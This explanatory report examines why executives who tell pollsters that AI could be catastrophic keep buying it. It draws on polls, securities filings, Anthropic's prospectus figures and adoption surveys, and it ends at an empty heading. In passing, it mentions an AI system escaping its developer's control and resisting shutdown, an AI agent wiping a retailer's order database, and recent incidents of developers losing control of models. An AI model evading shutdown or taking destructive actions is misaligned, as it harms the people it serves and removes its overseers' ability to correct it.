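# Why business leaders who fear AI catastrophe keep buying AI, and whether their purchases could make it safer

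## The question, and how a company's AI purchases reach the developers

Many business leaders say advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, yet their companies keep buying it. In a 2023 Yale poll, 42% of chief executives said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. Most large companies have since adopted AI models, and sales at the firms that sell them have grown many times over.

Why do business leaders who fear AI catastrophe keep buying AI, and could their companies, as customers, push the sellers toward safer practices? The answers depend on who sells, who buys, what the buyers fear, and where the money goes after a company pays its AI bill.

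### Sellers, buyers and two kinds of harm

A developer is a company that trains AI models and decides how to train them, how to test them and when to release them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are developers. Frontier models are the most capable models of the moment. A deployer is a company that buys or uses AI models in its own work or products, and it decides whether to buy, from whom and on what terms. The retailer Walmart and the drug maker Lilly are deployers, and Anthropic included case studies of both in the papers for its 2026 stock market listing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

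Under the EU's AI Act, a company that builds Claude into a product and sells that product can count as a "provider" of an AI system. In this report, such a company is still a deployer, because it pays someone else for the model.

The word "risk" also covers two different kinds of harm. AI catastrophe means harm on the scale of mass death, loss of human control or human extinction, for example from an AI system that spreads beyond its developer's reach and that nobody can shut down. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic issued new warnings about such dangers in September 2026, according to ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Private loss is harm to the company that deploys the AI, as when an AI agent wipes a retailer's order database the week before Christmas and the retailer loses the sales.

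Even a report written by specialists, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists "reliability challenges" and "loss of control" side by side as malfunctions. So an executive who tells a pollster "I worry about AI risk" could mean either. The difference matters a great deal for what the company does next, because backups, insurance and a well-drafted contract reduce its own losses but do almost nothing about catastrophe.

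### From the invoice to the developer

Anthropic's accounts best show how a company's AI purchases reach a developer, because Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026 and sold shares to the public in November. Its numbers do not apply to every rival, since Google, for example, can pay for models with advertising revenue.

The simplest purchase is a subscription. The company pays a fixed monthly price per employee for a chat assistant or a coding tool.

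Most of the money comes instead from pay-per-use access. The deployer's own software sends requests to the model through an API (the interface by which one program calls another), and the developer charges by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses on usage-based fees. Once somebody approves the account, spending rises with every new use an engineer finds for it, without anyone having to decide again.

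Spending can fall just as easily. Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already cut back because of the cost, and advises buyers to resist long contracts. Anthropic encourages long commitments by offering cheaper tokens to customers who promise a minimum spend over several years. According to Kahn, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted business still to deliver in June 2026, which is less than it had sold in the previous three months.

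Then there is cloud resale. Amazon sells Claude to its own business customers through a service called Bedrock, as Fortune (2026) described, and the research firm Sacra lists Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as further routes. A company with an Amazon account can add Claude to a bill it already pays. This channel supplied 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). (The 48% and the 80% overlap. One is about where customers buy, the other about how they pay.)

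Resale puts a third party with its own interests between the worried buyer and the developer. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, rent it computing power, collect money from its customers and compete with it. In 2025 they kept about 16 cents of each dollar that Anthropic sold through them, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), which draws on a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters obtained. Anthropic also warned in that draft that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms.

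Some companies that deploy AI never choose a model. They buy a customer-service or accounting program whose maker chose Claude and built it in. A finance director could worry about Anthropic or OpenAI in particular and not know which of them the firm is indirectly paying.

### Who in the company decides

In a typical large company, several offices share the decision to buy AI. The chief executive and the board set the direction and budget. Technology staff compare models and run a trial. Security staff check what data will leave the company and who could access it, while lawyers negotiate liability, data ownership and compliance with privacy law. Purchasing staff run procurement, the process of selecting, vetting and contracting with suppliers, and often send the seller a vendor questionnaire, a standard list of security, privacy and compliance questions. In a small firm, one person may do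 all of this in an afternoon and pay by credit card.

Each of these offices can hold up a purchase for reasons within its own area of responsibility, and those reasons mostly concern losses to the company. It is hard to say which office would be responsible for considering AI catastrophe. The security team protects the company's systems, and the lawyers protect the company. The chief executive has the widest view and may well be the person who told a pollster that AI could end humanity, but chief executives rarely read vendor questionnaires. The analyst who reads them may have no opinion about catastrophe, or may have a strong one and nowhere on the form to record it. So the statement "companies fear AI but buy it anyway" may combine one person's fear with another person's purchase.

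### How the money becomes a new model

Customers, investors and lenders all pay for new frontier models, and customers pay a larger share than they might suppose. In the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, Anthropic had revenue of about $16.3 billion. It spent $2.4 billion on the computing that served its customers, equal to about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, equal to about 60 cents. In this sense, a company that uses Claude to read invoices is also helping to pay for Claude's successors.

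Anthropic could have paid the $9.7 billion with its investors' money rather than its customers'. In 2025 it took in nearly $4.6 billion and made an operating loss of more than $8 billion, so customers covered a little over a third of its operating costs. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating loss of only $693 million for the first half of 2026, when customers covered about 96%. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. (*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a lower figure, $122 billion.) By mid-2026, customers were paying nearly all the current bills, and the investors' money was mostly a reserve.

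The reserve exists because of Anthropic's spending commitments. In October, Tully counted seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which could not be cancelled. By the November listing, the prospectus put committed infrastructure spending at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). No plausible reserve could cover that. The share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The total rose to about $93.5 billion after the banks used their option on extra shares, based on the share count and price that Anthropic (2026) published when the sale closed.

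Anthropic covers part of the gap with debt. The chip company Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of IOU, instead of cash rent for equipment. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying each quarter. This lets Anthropic use the chips now and pay for them out of future revenue.

These streams depend on one another. Google can make up to $30 billion of its funding conditional on Anthropic's reaching revenue targets, which are blacked out in the published contracts. A customer's payment can therefore both fund Anthropic's computing and count toward a target that releases more of Google's money. Sales also affect how much shareholders will pay for the stock and how much lenders will risk.

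This both strengthens and weakens customers' influence. A developer with fixed costs and customers who can leave at will has strong reason to care what they want. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic wrote in the prospectus. But the same need is a reason to release stronger models sooner, and most customers usually want stronger models. A developer that holds eight times its half-year revenue in reserve can also withstand a small boycott.

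### Some terms for the argument

The attitude-behaviour gap is the difference between what people say they value or fear and what they do. For example, someone may call factory farming cruel and then buy the cheapest chicken in the shop. This need not be hypocrisy, since the shopper may be short of money or may think, correctly, that one purchase will not affect the farm.

An external cost is a harm that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from the price. For example, a driver who joins a rush-hour queue delays everyone behind but pays nothing for the delay. AI catastrophe would be an extreme external cost. The buyer would be only one of billions harmed, and the price of the AI doesn't include the harm to the buyer or to anyone else.

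A decision is pivotal if it changes the outcome, given what everyone else does, as a vote that breaks a tie does. No single vote is pivotal in an election that ends 5,000 to 3,000. By Tully's account, Anthropic has 11,900 business customers that each bring in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. A customer that spends $100,000 a year supplies about two millionths of Anthropic's revenue. But two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025, as 龙 reported, and either could get a meeting with anyone at the company.

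Replacement is the share of one buyer's withdrawn demand that other buyers take up. If a fan returns a ticket to a sold-out concert, somebody else buys it, so replacement is 100% and the band loses nothing. If the hall is half empty, the returned ticket goes unsold and the band loses the full price. A deployer that cancels a $1 million contract when replacement is 70% costs the developer $300,000. Replacement should be high when developers are short of computing power, because the capacity one customer gives up can go straight to the next in line.

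The economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers can exert pressure, which he called exit (they stop buying) and voice (they keep buying and demand change). Parents unhappy with a school can move their child elsewhere or stay and stand for the school board. Usage-based contracts make it easy in principle to leave an AI developer, though a company that has rebuilt its work around one model may find it harder in practice. To use voice, a company needs someone with the standing to speak and a reason to do so.

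### Three explanations

Executives' reported fear may be shallow, or may not mean what it seems to. A chief executive who ticks "could destroy humanity" on a conference questionnaire has spent a few seconds on an answer with no consequences. Others may have had job losses or a data leak in mind, or thought a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe was enough to tick the box. On this view, there is no real gap between fear and buying to explain. The answers should then vary considerably with the wording of the question, and executives who report the fear should buy much as others do, even where caution would be easy. A campaign of worried customers would also have little to build on.

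Or the fear may be sincere but useless to act on alone. An executive can believe that AI might kill everyone and also see that the company's contract is two millionths of one developer's revenue, that other buyers would replace most of the lost demand, and that competitors would go on using the models. Buying is then a reasonable choice for a frightened person, as driving to work is for a commuter who worries about the climate but has no bus. Because executives like this lack a way to act together, they should favour rules that bind every company at once. They should also behave differently in the few cases where their own decision would change the outcome.

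The remaining possibility is that the fear is sincere and the company could usefully act on it, but incentives and psychology stop it from doing so. For example, a buyer can ask a developer for its safety test results, or prefer the more careful of two similar sellers, without giving up AI. But a purchasing manager earns a bonus for savings and speed, nobody is responsible for considering catastrophe, and each person in the chain can assume that somebody else has thought about it. People also get used to a danger that has not hurt them so far. If this explanation is right, a change in procedure, such as naming a responsible person or adding a question to the purchasing form, should change what companies buy even when nobody's beliefs change.

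More than one of these can be true of the same company. The chief executive may be right that the firm cannot change a developer's behavior by no longer buying from it, while the purchasing department passes up an easy chance to ask the developer for something.

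## What executives say in polls and in securities filings

The 42% figure comes from a short poll of 119 chief executives at one online event in June 2023. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, had invited business leaders to the event to talk about AI. Egan reported the results for CNN in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*. About 40 of the executives (34%) said AI could destroy humanity within ten years, and about 10 (8%) said it could do so within five. The other 69 or so (58%) said that could never happen and that they were "not worried".

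If the fear behind the 42% is shallow, executives' answers should change with the wording of the question. They do, starting with the Yale poll.

### What the Yale poll measured

The worried chief executives said that AI has the potential to destroy humanity. They gave no probability, and even a tiny chance would justify that answer. Most astronomers would agree that an asteroid has the potential to destroy humanity, but few of them worry much about it. Some journalists made the executives' answer sound stronger than it was. Taylor (2023) used "fear" in the headline *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, and Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* reported that the 42% "expected it might" happen.

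The poll also offered only three answers, which Egan reports as five years, ten years or never. An executive who thought AI might kill everyone in 2045 had no accurate option. The "never" answer was also combined with "not worried", though a person can rule out extinction and still worry a great deal about AI. So the 42% probably includes people who thought the danger very unlikely, and the 58% may include people who thought it real but further off.

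Yale also asked whether the potential catastrophe from AI was overstated. According to Egan, 42% of the chief executives said it was and 58% said it was not. In the main question, 58% had said that AI could never destroy humanity. If all 119 people answered both questions, at least 16% of them, about 19 people, said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the potential catastrophe was not overstated. That is an odd result for a poll that people cite as proof of alarm, although someone could hold both views, for example by taking "catastrophe" to mean mass unemployment, or by thinking that the public was about as alarmed as it should be.

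Chief Executive, a magazine for company leaders, reported the same question with the results reversed: 42% said AI could have catastrophic implications and 58% said it could not. In that version, the two answers are consistent. One of the two reports is probably mistaken, and CNN's wording looks closer to the original. Both outlets say that Yale used the word "overstated" in a parallel question about AI's opportunities. If the catastrophe question used it too, a "yes" meaning that the risk is overstated would be easy to misread as a "yes" to catastrophe.

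The question about opportunities matters more for explaining why these people buy AI. Only 13% of the chief executives called the opportunity overstated. Again assuming that everyone answered both questions, at least 29% of them, about 35 people, thought both that AI could destroy humanity within ten years and that the opportunity was not overstated. Chief Executive describes one company leader after another giving examples of how they already used AI. Walmart's Doug McMillon, who took part in the poll, called it "really an exciting time". Neither outlet reports who gave which answer, so readers cannot match a chief executive's fear with that company's purchases.

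The poll is also weak evidence about chief executives in general. Sonnenfeld chose whom to invite, and those who came had chosen to spend time discussing AI. A few weeks earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI and other AI leaders had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so the idea was being widely discussed. A random sample of 119 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, but no such margin can be calculated for an invited group. General attitudes, even sincere ones, also often predict specific actions poorly.

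### Who has asked since

Nobody appears to have asked a group of chief executives the extinction question again. Sonnenfeld ran another summit in June 2024. In *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their sectors*, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2024) describe leaders talking about practical uses, such as shorter checkout queues at the grocer Kroger and a banking assistant at Bank of America.

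*AI CEOs call for industry slowdown* (Bond, Neely and Nadworny, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined calls for the industry to slow down. That would have been a good time to poll executives, but pollsters surveyed other groups. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The think tank IST surveyed national-security leaders for *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, and closed its survey before the recent incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models.

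In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. In another poll, about two-thirds of Americans surveyed saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

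Quinnipiac's 73% and Yale's 42% don't show that the public is far more frightened than business leaders, because the polls were three years apart and worded differently. Quinnipiac asked about concern, set no deadline, and used "threaten" where Yale had "destroy". When the Quinnipiac respondents had to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

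### The nearest measures among executives

The best evidence on wording comes from people who run corporate technology. Gartner's *CIOs and AI fears* reports a poll of 114 chief information officers, who are much closer to the purchase of AI than a chief executive is. The poll is undated, but it quotes the extinction statement of May 2023, so it is later than that. Gartner, a research firm that advises technology departments, asked the same people about the danger in several ways:

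| What Gartner asked | What the 114 technology chiefs answered |
|---|---|
| How concerned are you about AI as an existential threat? | 72% slightly or moderately, 19% not at all |
| How worried are you about losing control of advanced AI? | 90% at least slightly, 50% only slightly |
| Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | 67% agreed, 20% disagreed |
| Will AI have a good or bad influence on humanity overall? | 69% good, 11% bad |

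A journalist could accurately report this poll as "two-thirds of technology chiefs want action on AI extinction" or as "nine in ten have little or no fear of it". The answers are compatible, because a person can think a disaster unlikely and still want governments to work on preventing it, as people do with nuclear accidents. Together, they suggest widespread mild worry, with only about 9% more than moderately concerned. Mild worry would be enough for many people to answer "yes" to a question about AI's potential, but not for many to cancel a contract.

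Just Capital, a nonprofit that polls Americans about how companies should behave, asked 111 corporate leaders in the autumn of 2025 to rank five AI safety risks, including loss of control (*American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment*, 2025). Disinformation came first or second for 65% of them, malicious use for 49%, and loss of control for 21%. The figure for loss of control is about half the 40% that random rankings would have produced. Members of the public ranked four of the five risks almost equally.

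A ranking shows only which risks worry people more than others, so an executive terrified of all five would still have to put three of them below the top two. But the same leaders were not generally terrified, since 93% expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years.

Just Capital repeated the exercise in January 2026 with 103 corporate leaders. In its report, *American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2026), loss of control fell notably in the overall ranking, which also includes the answers of investors and the public. The drop is not good evidence that executives had stopped worrying, because Just Capital had also added inaccurate outputs, data breaches, poor data governance and "erosion of human oversight" to the list. More options push every old option down, and "erosion of human oversight" must have taken some votes directly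 from loss of control. Just Capital suggests instead that people had become more realistic about near-term risks.

Over the same months, the share of corporate leaders highly concerned about AI "safety and security" rose from 46% to 52%. With samples of about a hundred, a six-point change could easily be chance. The phrase also covers accidents, misuse and any other harmful consequence, from a chatbot's bad advice to a bioweapon.

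### When "AI risk" means a risk to the business

Just Capital's interviews show that executives can use "safety" to mean protection from ordinary business risks. Asked about spending on AI safety, the head of technology at a medical device maker described a company that feeds its design documents into an AI system and starts to wonder where the data is going. A senior engineer at a manufacturer said many companies were "slow-walking" AI because if something went wrong, their own brands would suffer, whatever their contracts with suppliers promised. Both were describing losses to the companies themselves, and the risk of those losses did make companies more careful.

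In February 2026, the Conference Board, a business research group, and the Business Council, an association of chief executives, asked 142 chief executives about risks to their industries. According to Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now*, 60% named AI or new technology, making it the top risk for the first time since the question was first asked in 2024. In the previous quarter, 53% had named it, and it ranked third behind geopolitics and cyber risk.

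Inc. Arabia describes two worries behind the chief executives' answer. A company that spends too little on AI may fall behind its rivals, and one that spends too much may waste the money and anger its investors. Neither worry involves harm to anyone outside the business, and the first is a reason to buy more AI. In line with that worry, the share of chief executives expecting to increase capital spending rose from 22% to 35% in one quarter, and their overall confidence rose too. The finding that 60% of chief executives call AI a top risk is therefore especially misleading as a measure of fear of catastrophe, because it looks like a larger version of the Yale result but measures something close to the opposite.

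Many executives also worry about cybersecurity. About nine in ten American chief executives told the accounting firm KPMG that they were concerned about AI-powered malware and phishing, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). For *AI Radar 2026* (2026), the consulting firm BCG asked executives for their three main AI concerns, and data privacy and cybersecurity came top, at 53%.

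Executives may reveal more when they say what rules they would accept. Researchers at the University of Maryland surveyed 885 executives and middle managers at American companies, about 58% of which already used AI. In Maryland Smith's *Center for Global Business Survey of U.S. Business Executives Assesses AI Impact* (2024), roughly 75% supported a legal duty to be transparent about AI use and data collection. Support for outside audits of algorithms for bias was similar. About 72% supported a duty to explain automated decisions. (Maryland's page describes that last group as "strongly" in favour. Architecture & Governance's *U.S. Business Leaders Address AI Impact and Regulation Sentiments in Recent Survey* has "strongly or somewhat", which is how Maryland counted the others and is probably right.)

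Three-quarters of the respondents backed rules like these even though the rules would apply to their own companies. In Just Capital's January 2026 poll, 78% of corporate leaders thought AI needed more oversight than social media had received. These results fit leaders who feel unable to act alone, but they are only weak evidence that leaders fear catastrophe. The Maryland rules deal with bias, data and opaque decisions, and the personal fear that the university reported was about careers. Roughly 20% of its respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI would hurt their own prospects.

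### What companies tell their shareholders

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must file a yearly report, called a 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. One section describes the business, and another must list the most significant risks to the company or its securities. Executives risk little by answering a poll, but a false or incomplete 10-K can bring SEC penalties, lawsuits from investors and, in serious cases, criminal charges.

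In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University analysed more than 30,000 of these filings from over 7,000 companies. They wrote software to extract every sentence from five years of filings that contained words such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "chatbot" and "AGI". They checked 385 of the 110,000 matches by hand and found only two that had nothing to do with AI.

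The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section of their filings rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, with most of the rise coming after 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. The share that presented AI as part of their business grew more slowly, from 12% to nearly 25%. By 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, and only 7% did the reverse. The SEC's warnings to companies against "AI-washing", or exaggerating their use of AI, may be part of the reason, since a lawyer can more safely approve a warning about risk than a boast.

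Counting keywords doesn't show what the companies were worried about, so the researchers closely read the 2024 filings of 50 companies: the ten largest American technology firms, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that had listed AI as a risk for the first time that year without describing it as part of their business. Two of the researchers independently labelled 444 sentences about risk from these filings. They agreed on between 82% and 95.5% of the labels, depending on the category, and settled the rest by discussion.

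Companies cited legal risk most often, such as the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act or a dispute over who owns what a model produces. Competitive risk came next, with some companies warning that they might adopt AI too slowly and lose customers to faster rivals. These warnings to shareholders repeat the Conference Board's worry about spending too little, and a company's board that takes them seriously will approve more AI.

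The researchers also looked for mentions of harm to society, using a standard list compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The most common category includes cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, but the examples that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give from the filings are about cyberattacks and fraud. Of the 40 companies outside the big technology group, 23 had sentences in this category. The oil services company Baker Hughes, for instance, expected attackers to use AI. Other companies mentioned bias, leaks of private data and unreliable models. A Blackstone infrastructure fund told its investors that neither it nor the companies it owns could fully check how AI tools turn inputs into outputs.

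In the researchers' results, none of the 50 companies named catastrophe. MIT's list has entries for AI that pursues its own goals against human values and for AI with dangerous capabilities. The researchers found no disclosure about dangerous capabilities, and their table of results has no row for AI that pursues its own goals. The 50 companies included ten technology firms, among them Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Executives from Google and Microsoft had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

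Fifty companies are a small share of the roughly 3,000 that mentioned AI risk that year. If one company in twenty wrote a sentence about catastrophe, a random sample of 20 would include none of them more than a third of the time. Other filings may therefore contain such sentences, but they are unlikely to be common.

The legal test explains much of the silence. A company must disclose risks to itself and its securities, and investors use the list to decide whether to own its shares or another company's. The car-parts chain AutoZone, which was in the sample, has reason to tell its shareholders about a competitor with better AI. It has much less reason to tell them that AI might kill everyone, because no investor could avoid that risk by buying other shares. The SEC has also been asking for AI risks that are more specific to each company, and the risk of extinction is not specific to any of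 them.

Fear of lawsuits also gives companies little reason to disclose extinction risk. They list risks partly so that investors cannot later complain that they weren't warned, but that protection would be useless after human extinction, while admitting that a product might be dangerous can be used against a company in court. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that such concerns may keep companies from acknowledging the limits of their AI tools.

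A company could still report a lesser disaster as a business risk. If a government shut down an AI system that had caused serious harm, every company that relied on it would suddenly lose a supplier, and shareholders would want to know about that risk in advance. But the company would be warning them about an interrupted service, and would mention the harm to everyone else only as the reason for the interruption.

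The filings are therefore very weak evidence of whether the people who sign them are afraid. Earlier research on 10-Ks found that companies had under-reported climate and cybersecurity risks until regulators pushed them to disclose more, so executives may privately worry about risks their filings omit. The rise from 4% to 43% does not prove that concern grew either, since many of the new sentences are generic text that would fit almost any company.

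## What companies do: adoption, spending and withdrawals

The US Census Bureau estimated that 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, while economists working with the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta estimated 78%. If the lower estimate is right, many executives who fear AI may simply not be buying it, and there is less of a gap to explain between their fears and their companies' purchases.

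### What executives report about their own firms

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran the American, British and German surveys, and Macquarie University ran the Australian one. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. Those in the American and British surveys are unpaid and confirm their identity by phone, and their past forecasts of their own firms' sales and hiring have closely matched the later results.

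On average, 69% of the firms used AI. The share was 78% in the US, 71% in the UK (up from 61% in early 2025), 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia.

A firm could count toward the 69% without paying an AI developer anything. Executives ticked technologies on a list that included robotics (9% of firms), autonomous vehicles (3%) and image processing (20%). The entry closest to what OpenAI or Anthropic sells was text generation with large language models, which 41% ticked. That figure is only a rough guide to purchases, because some image and data tools also run on frontier models, and a firm whose staff use a free chatbot would tick the box without having bought anything.

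Few of the executives had seen much effect from AI. Over the previous three years, 89% reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. (The first version of the paper gave "over 80%" for both, which is why both sets of figures circulate.) Nearly a third of the firms did not use AI, so they had no effect to report. If every firm that reported a productivity effect was a user, about 16% of users had noticed one. The Census Bureau found similar results for employment. Among businesses that used AI, 95.7% said it had not changed their headcount, 2.3% said it had raised it and 2.0% said it had lowered it, according to Tabarrok (2026), *AI and Employment*.

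The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with productivity rising by an average of 1.4% and employment falling by 0.7%. Sixty percent expected no effect on productivity, 25% expected a gain of under 5%, and 12% expected a larger one. Yotzov and colleagues counted each gain under 5% as 2.5% and each larger one as 7.5%, so the 12% account for about three-fifths of the total expected gain.

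These answers make it less convincing that worried executives keep buying AI because it has greatly increased their companies' output, since most have seen no such gain. They seem to be paying for something that might matter later. On average, the executives themselves used AI for about an hour and a half a week, and 28% did not use it at all.

### Why the Census figure is so much lower

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses, asking whether they used AI in any of their functions during the previous two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% answered yes, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the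 Census releases by the consultancy Kent Applied.

Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the Bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that, from 19 October 2026, an executive order required the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The new wording does not seem to have confused respondents, and the first two results under it were 24.2% and 25.0%.

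Those autumn figures also give a crude test of whether alarm changes behaviour. The share of firms using AI did not fall in the weeks after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined calls for a slowdown in September 2026. But the survey could only have detected companies that stopped using AI altogether, because a company that halved its use would still have answered yes.

The gap between 18% and 78% has several causes. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, puts most weight on how the surveys count firms. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but these firms employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees are less than 1% of firms and employ 56% of workers. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, so its figure mostly describes small businesses. The Atlanta Fed's survey includes many more large firms and weights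 each answer by employment. Yotzov and colleagues present the 78% as a share of firms, but according to Allen it is closer to the share of workers whose employer uses AI.

The Census Bureau's own data suggest that this is only part of the answer. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed answers from about 117,000 businesses, which the Bureau had asked extra questions about AI between November 2025 and February 2026. When they weighted those answers by employment, the share using AI rose from 18% to 32%, according to the paper's abstract. Weighting therefore covers about 14 of the 60 points. Here are the main American estimates for the same winter, from lowest to highest:

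| What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any function, each firm counted once (Census Bureau) | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employees (Census Bureau) | 32% |
| Firms whose workers use AI for work tasks, weighted by employees (Census Bureau) | 41% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs (Real-Time Population Survey) | 41% |
| Firms using large language models, weighted by employees (Atlanta Fed) | 54% |
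| Firms using any AI, weighted by employees (Atlanta Fed) | 78% |

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how the questions are asked. The Census Bureau asks for a yes or no answer about AI use in a single two-week period. The Atlanta Fed asks executives which technologies on a list their firm currently uses, and the list helps them remember. A finance chief who thinks of AI as something for engineers might answer "no" to the Census Bureau, then tick "visual content creation" on the Atlanta Fed's list because the marketing team makes pictures with AI.

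Surveys of AI use also differ in who answers them. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) report in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* that when the Census Bureau tested its AI questions on businesses in 2023, some respondents worked in accounting and did not know the company's technical plans. About one in ten respondents still answers "do not know". Senior executives are better informed, but Allen points out that they may also feel pressure to report that their company is using AI. Only around 10% of the businesses the Bureau approached for the extra questions replied, so nobody can be sure how the rest would have answered.

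According to the 2024 Census paper, companies that unknowingly use AI built into a supplier's software may also count as non-users, even though their subscriptions help pay a developer.

British surveys show the same split. A government survey found that the share of businesses using AI rose from 16% to 32% in a year, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026). Interviewers reached 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). Weeks earlier, the Bank of England's panel had put the figure at 71%, more than twice as high, but both surveys found use rising.

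Payment records avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on anybody's definition of AI. By September 2026, more than half of the businesses that use Ramp, a corporate card issuer, were paying for an AI product or service, according to *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms.

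Small firms dominate the Census count but probably have the least influence on AI developers as customers. The Census Bureau counts a bank and a dental practice as one firm each, while Anthropic's large accounts number in the thousands. Among firms with 250 or more employees, 41% reported using AI by early October 2026, according to Willison's average of six surveys. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the rate was already 50% to 60% the previous winter. Most American businesses therefore don't use AI, but most companies that spend enough for a developer to notice probably do.

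Most companies that use AI also use it for only a few things. The 2026 Census paper found that 57% of them had AI in three or fewer of 15 business functions, most often sales and marketing. Employees mainly used it for writing and editing. A company like that could stop using AI without much disruption, and its leaders may never have thought of continuing as a decision, so its continued use is weak evidence of how they weigh catastrophe against profit.

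### Why some firms stay out

If fear of catastrophe kept companies away from AI, it should show up in the reasons non-users give. The questionnaire for the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) lists ten possible reasons for not planning to use AI in the next six months, including cost, a lack of skilled workers, laws that restrict its use, "concerns about bias" and "concerns about privacy/security". Danger to people outside the company is not on the list, so an executive who avoided AI for fear of catastrophe would have to pick "Other" and write it in.

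In North Carolina, where businesses closely resemble the national average on the survey's main measures, 63% of businesses with no plans to use AI said it was not applicable to them, according to Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*. The next most common reasons were lack of knowledge and worries about privacy or security, at roughly 22% each, and only 7% named cost. Respondents could give several reasons. "Not applicable" was also the most common answer nationally when the Bureau first asked, in the winter of 2023 to 2024.

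Privacy concerns are the best evidence in the representative data that worry keeps companies from adopting AI. About 56% of North Carolina businesses had no plans to use it, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, and 22% of those cited privacy, which is about one in eight of all businesses in the state. Their worry was about data, a loss that would fall on the firm itself.

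The Bureau did not include fear of catastrophe among its possible answers, so the number of other companies that avoid AI for that reason is unknown. It is unlikely to be large, because most non-users see no use for AI.

### What consultancies and sellers report about spending

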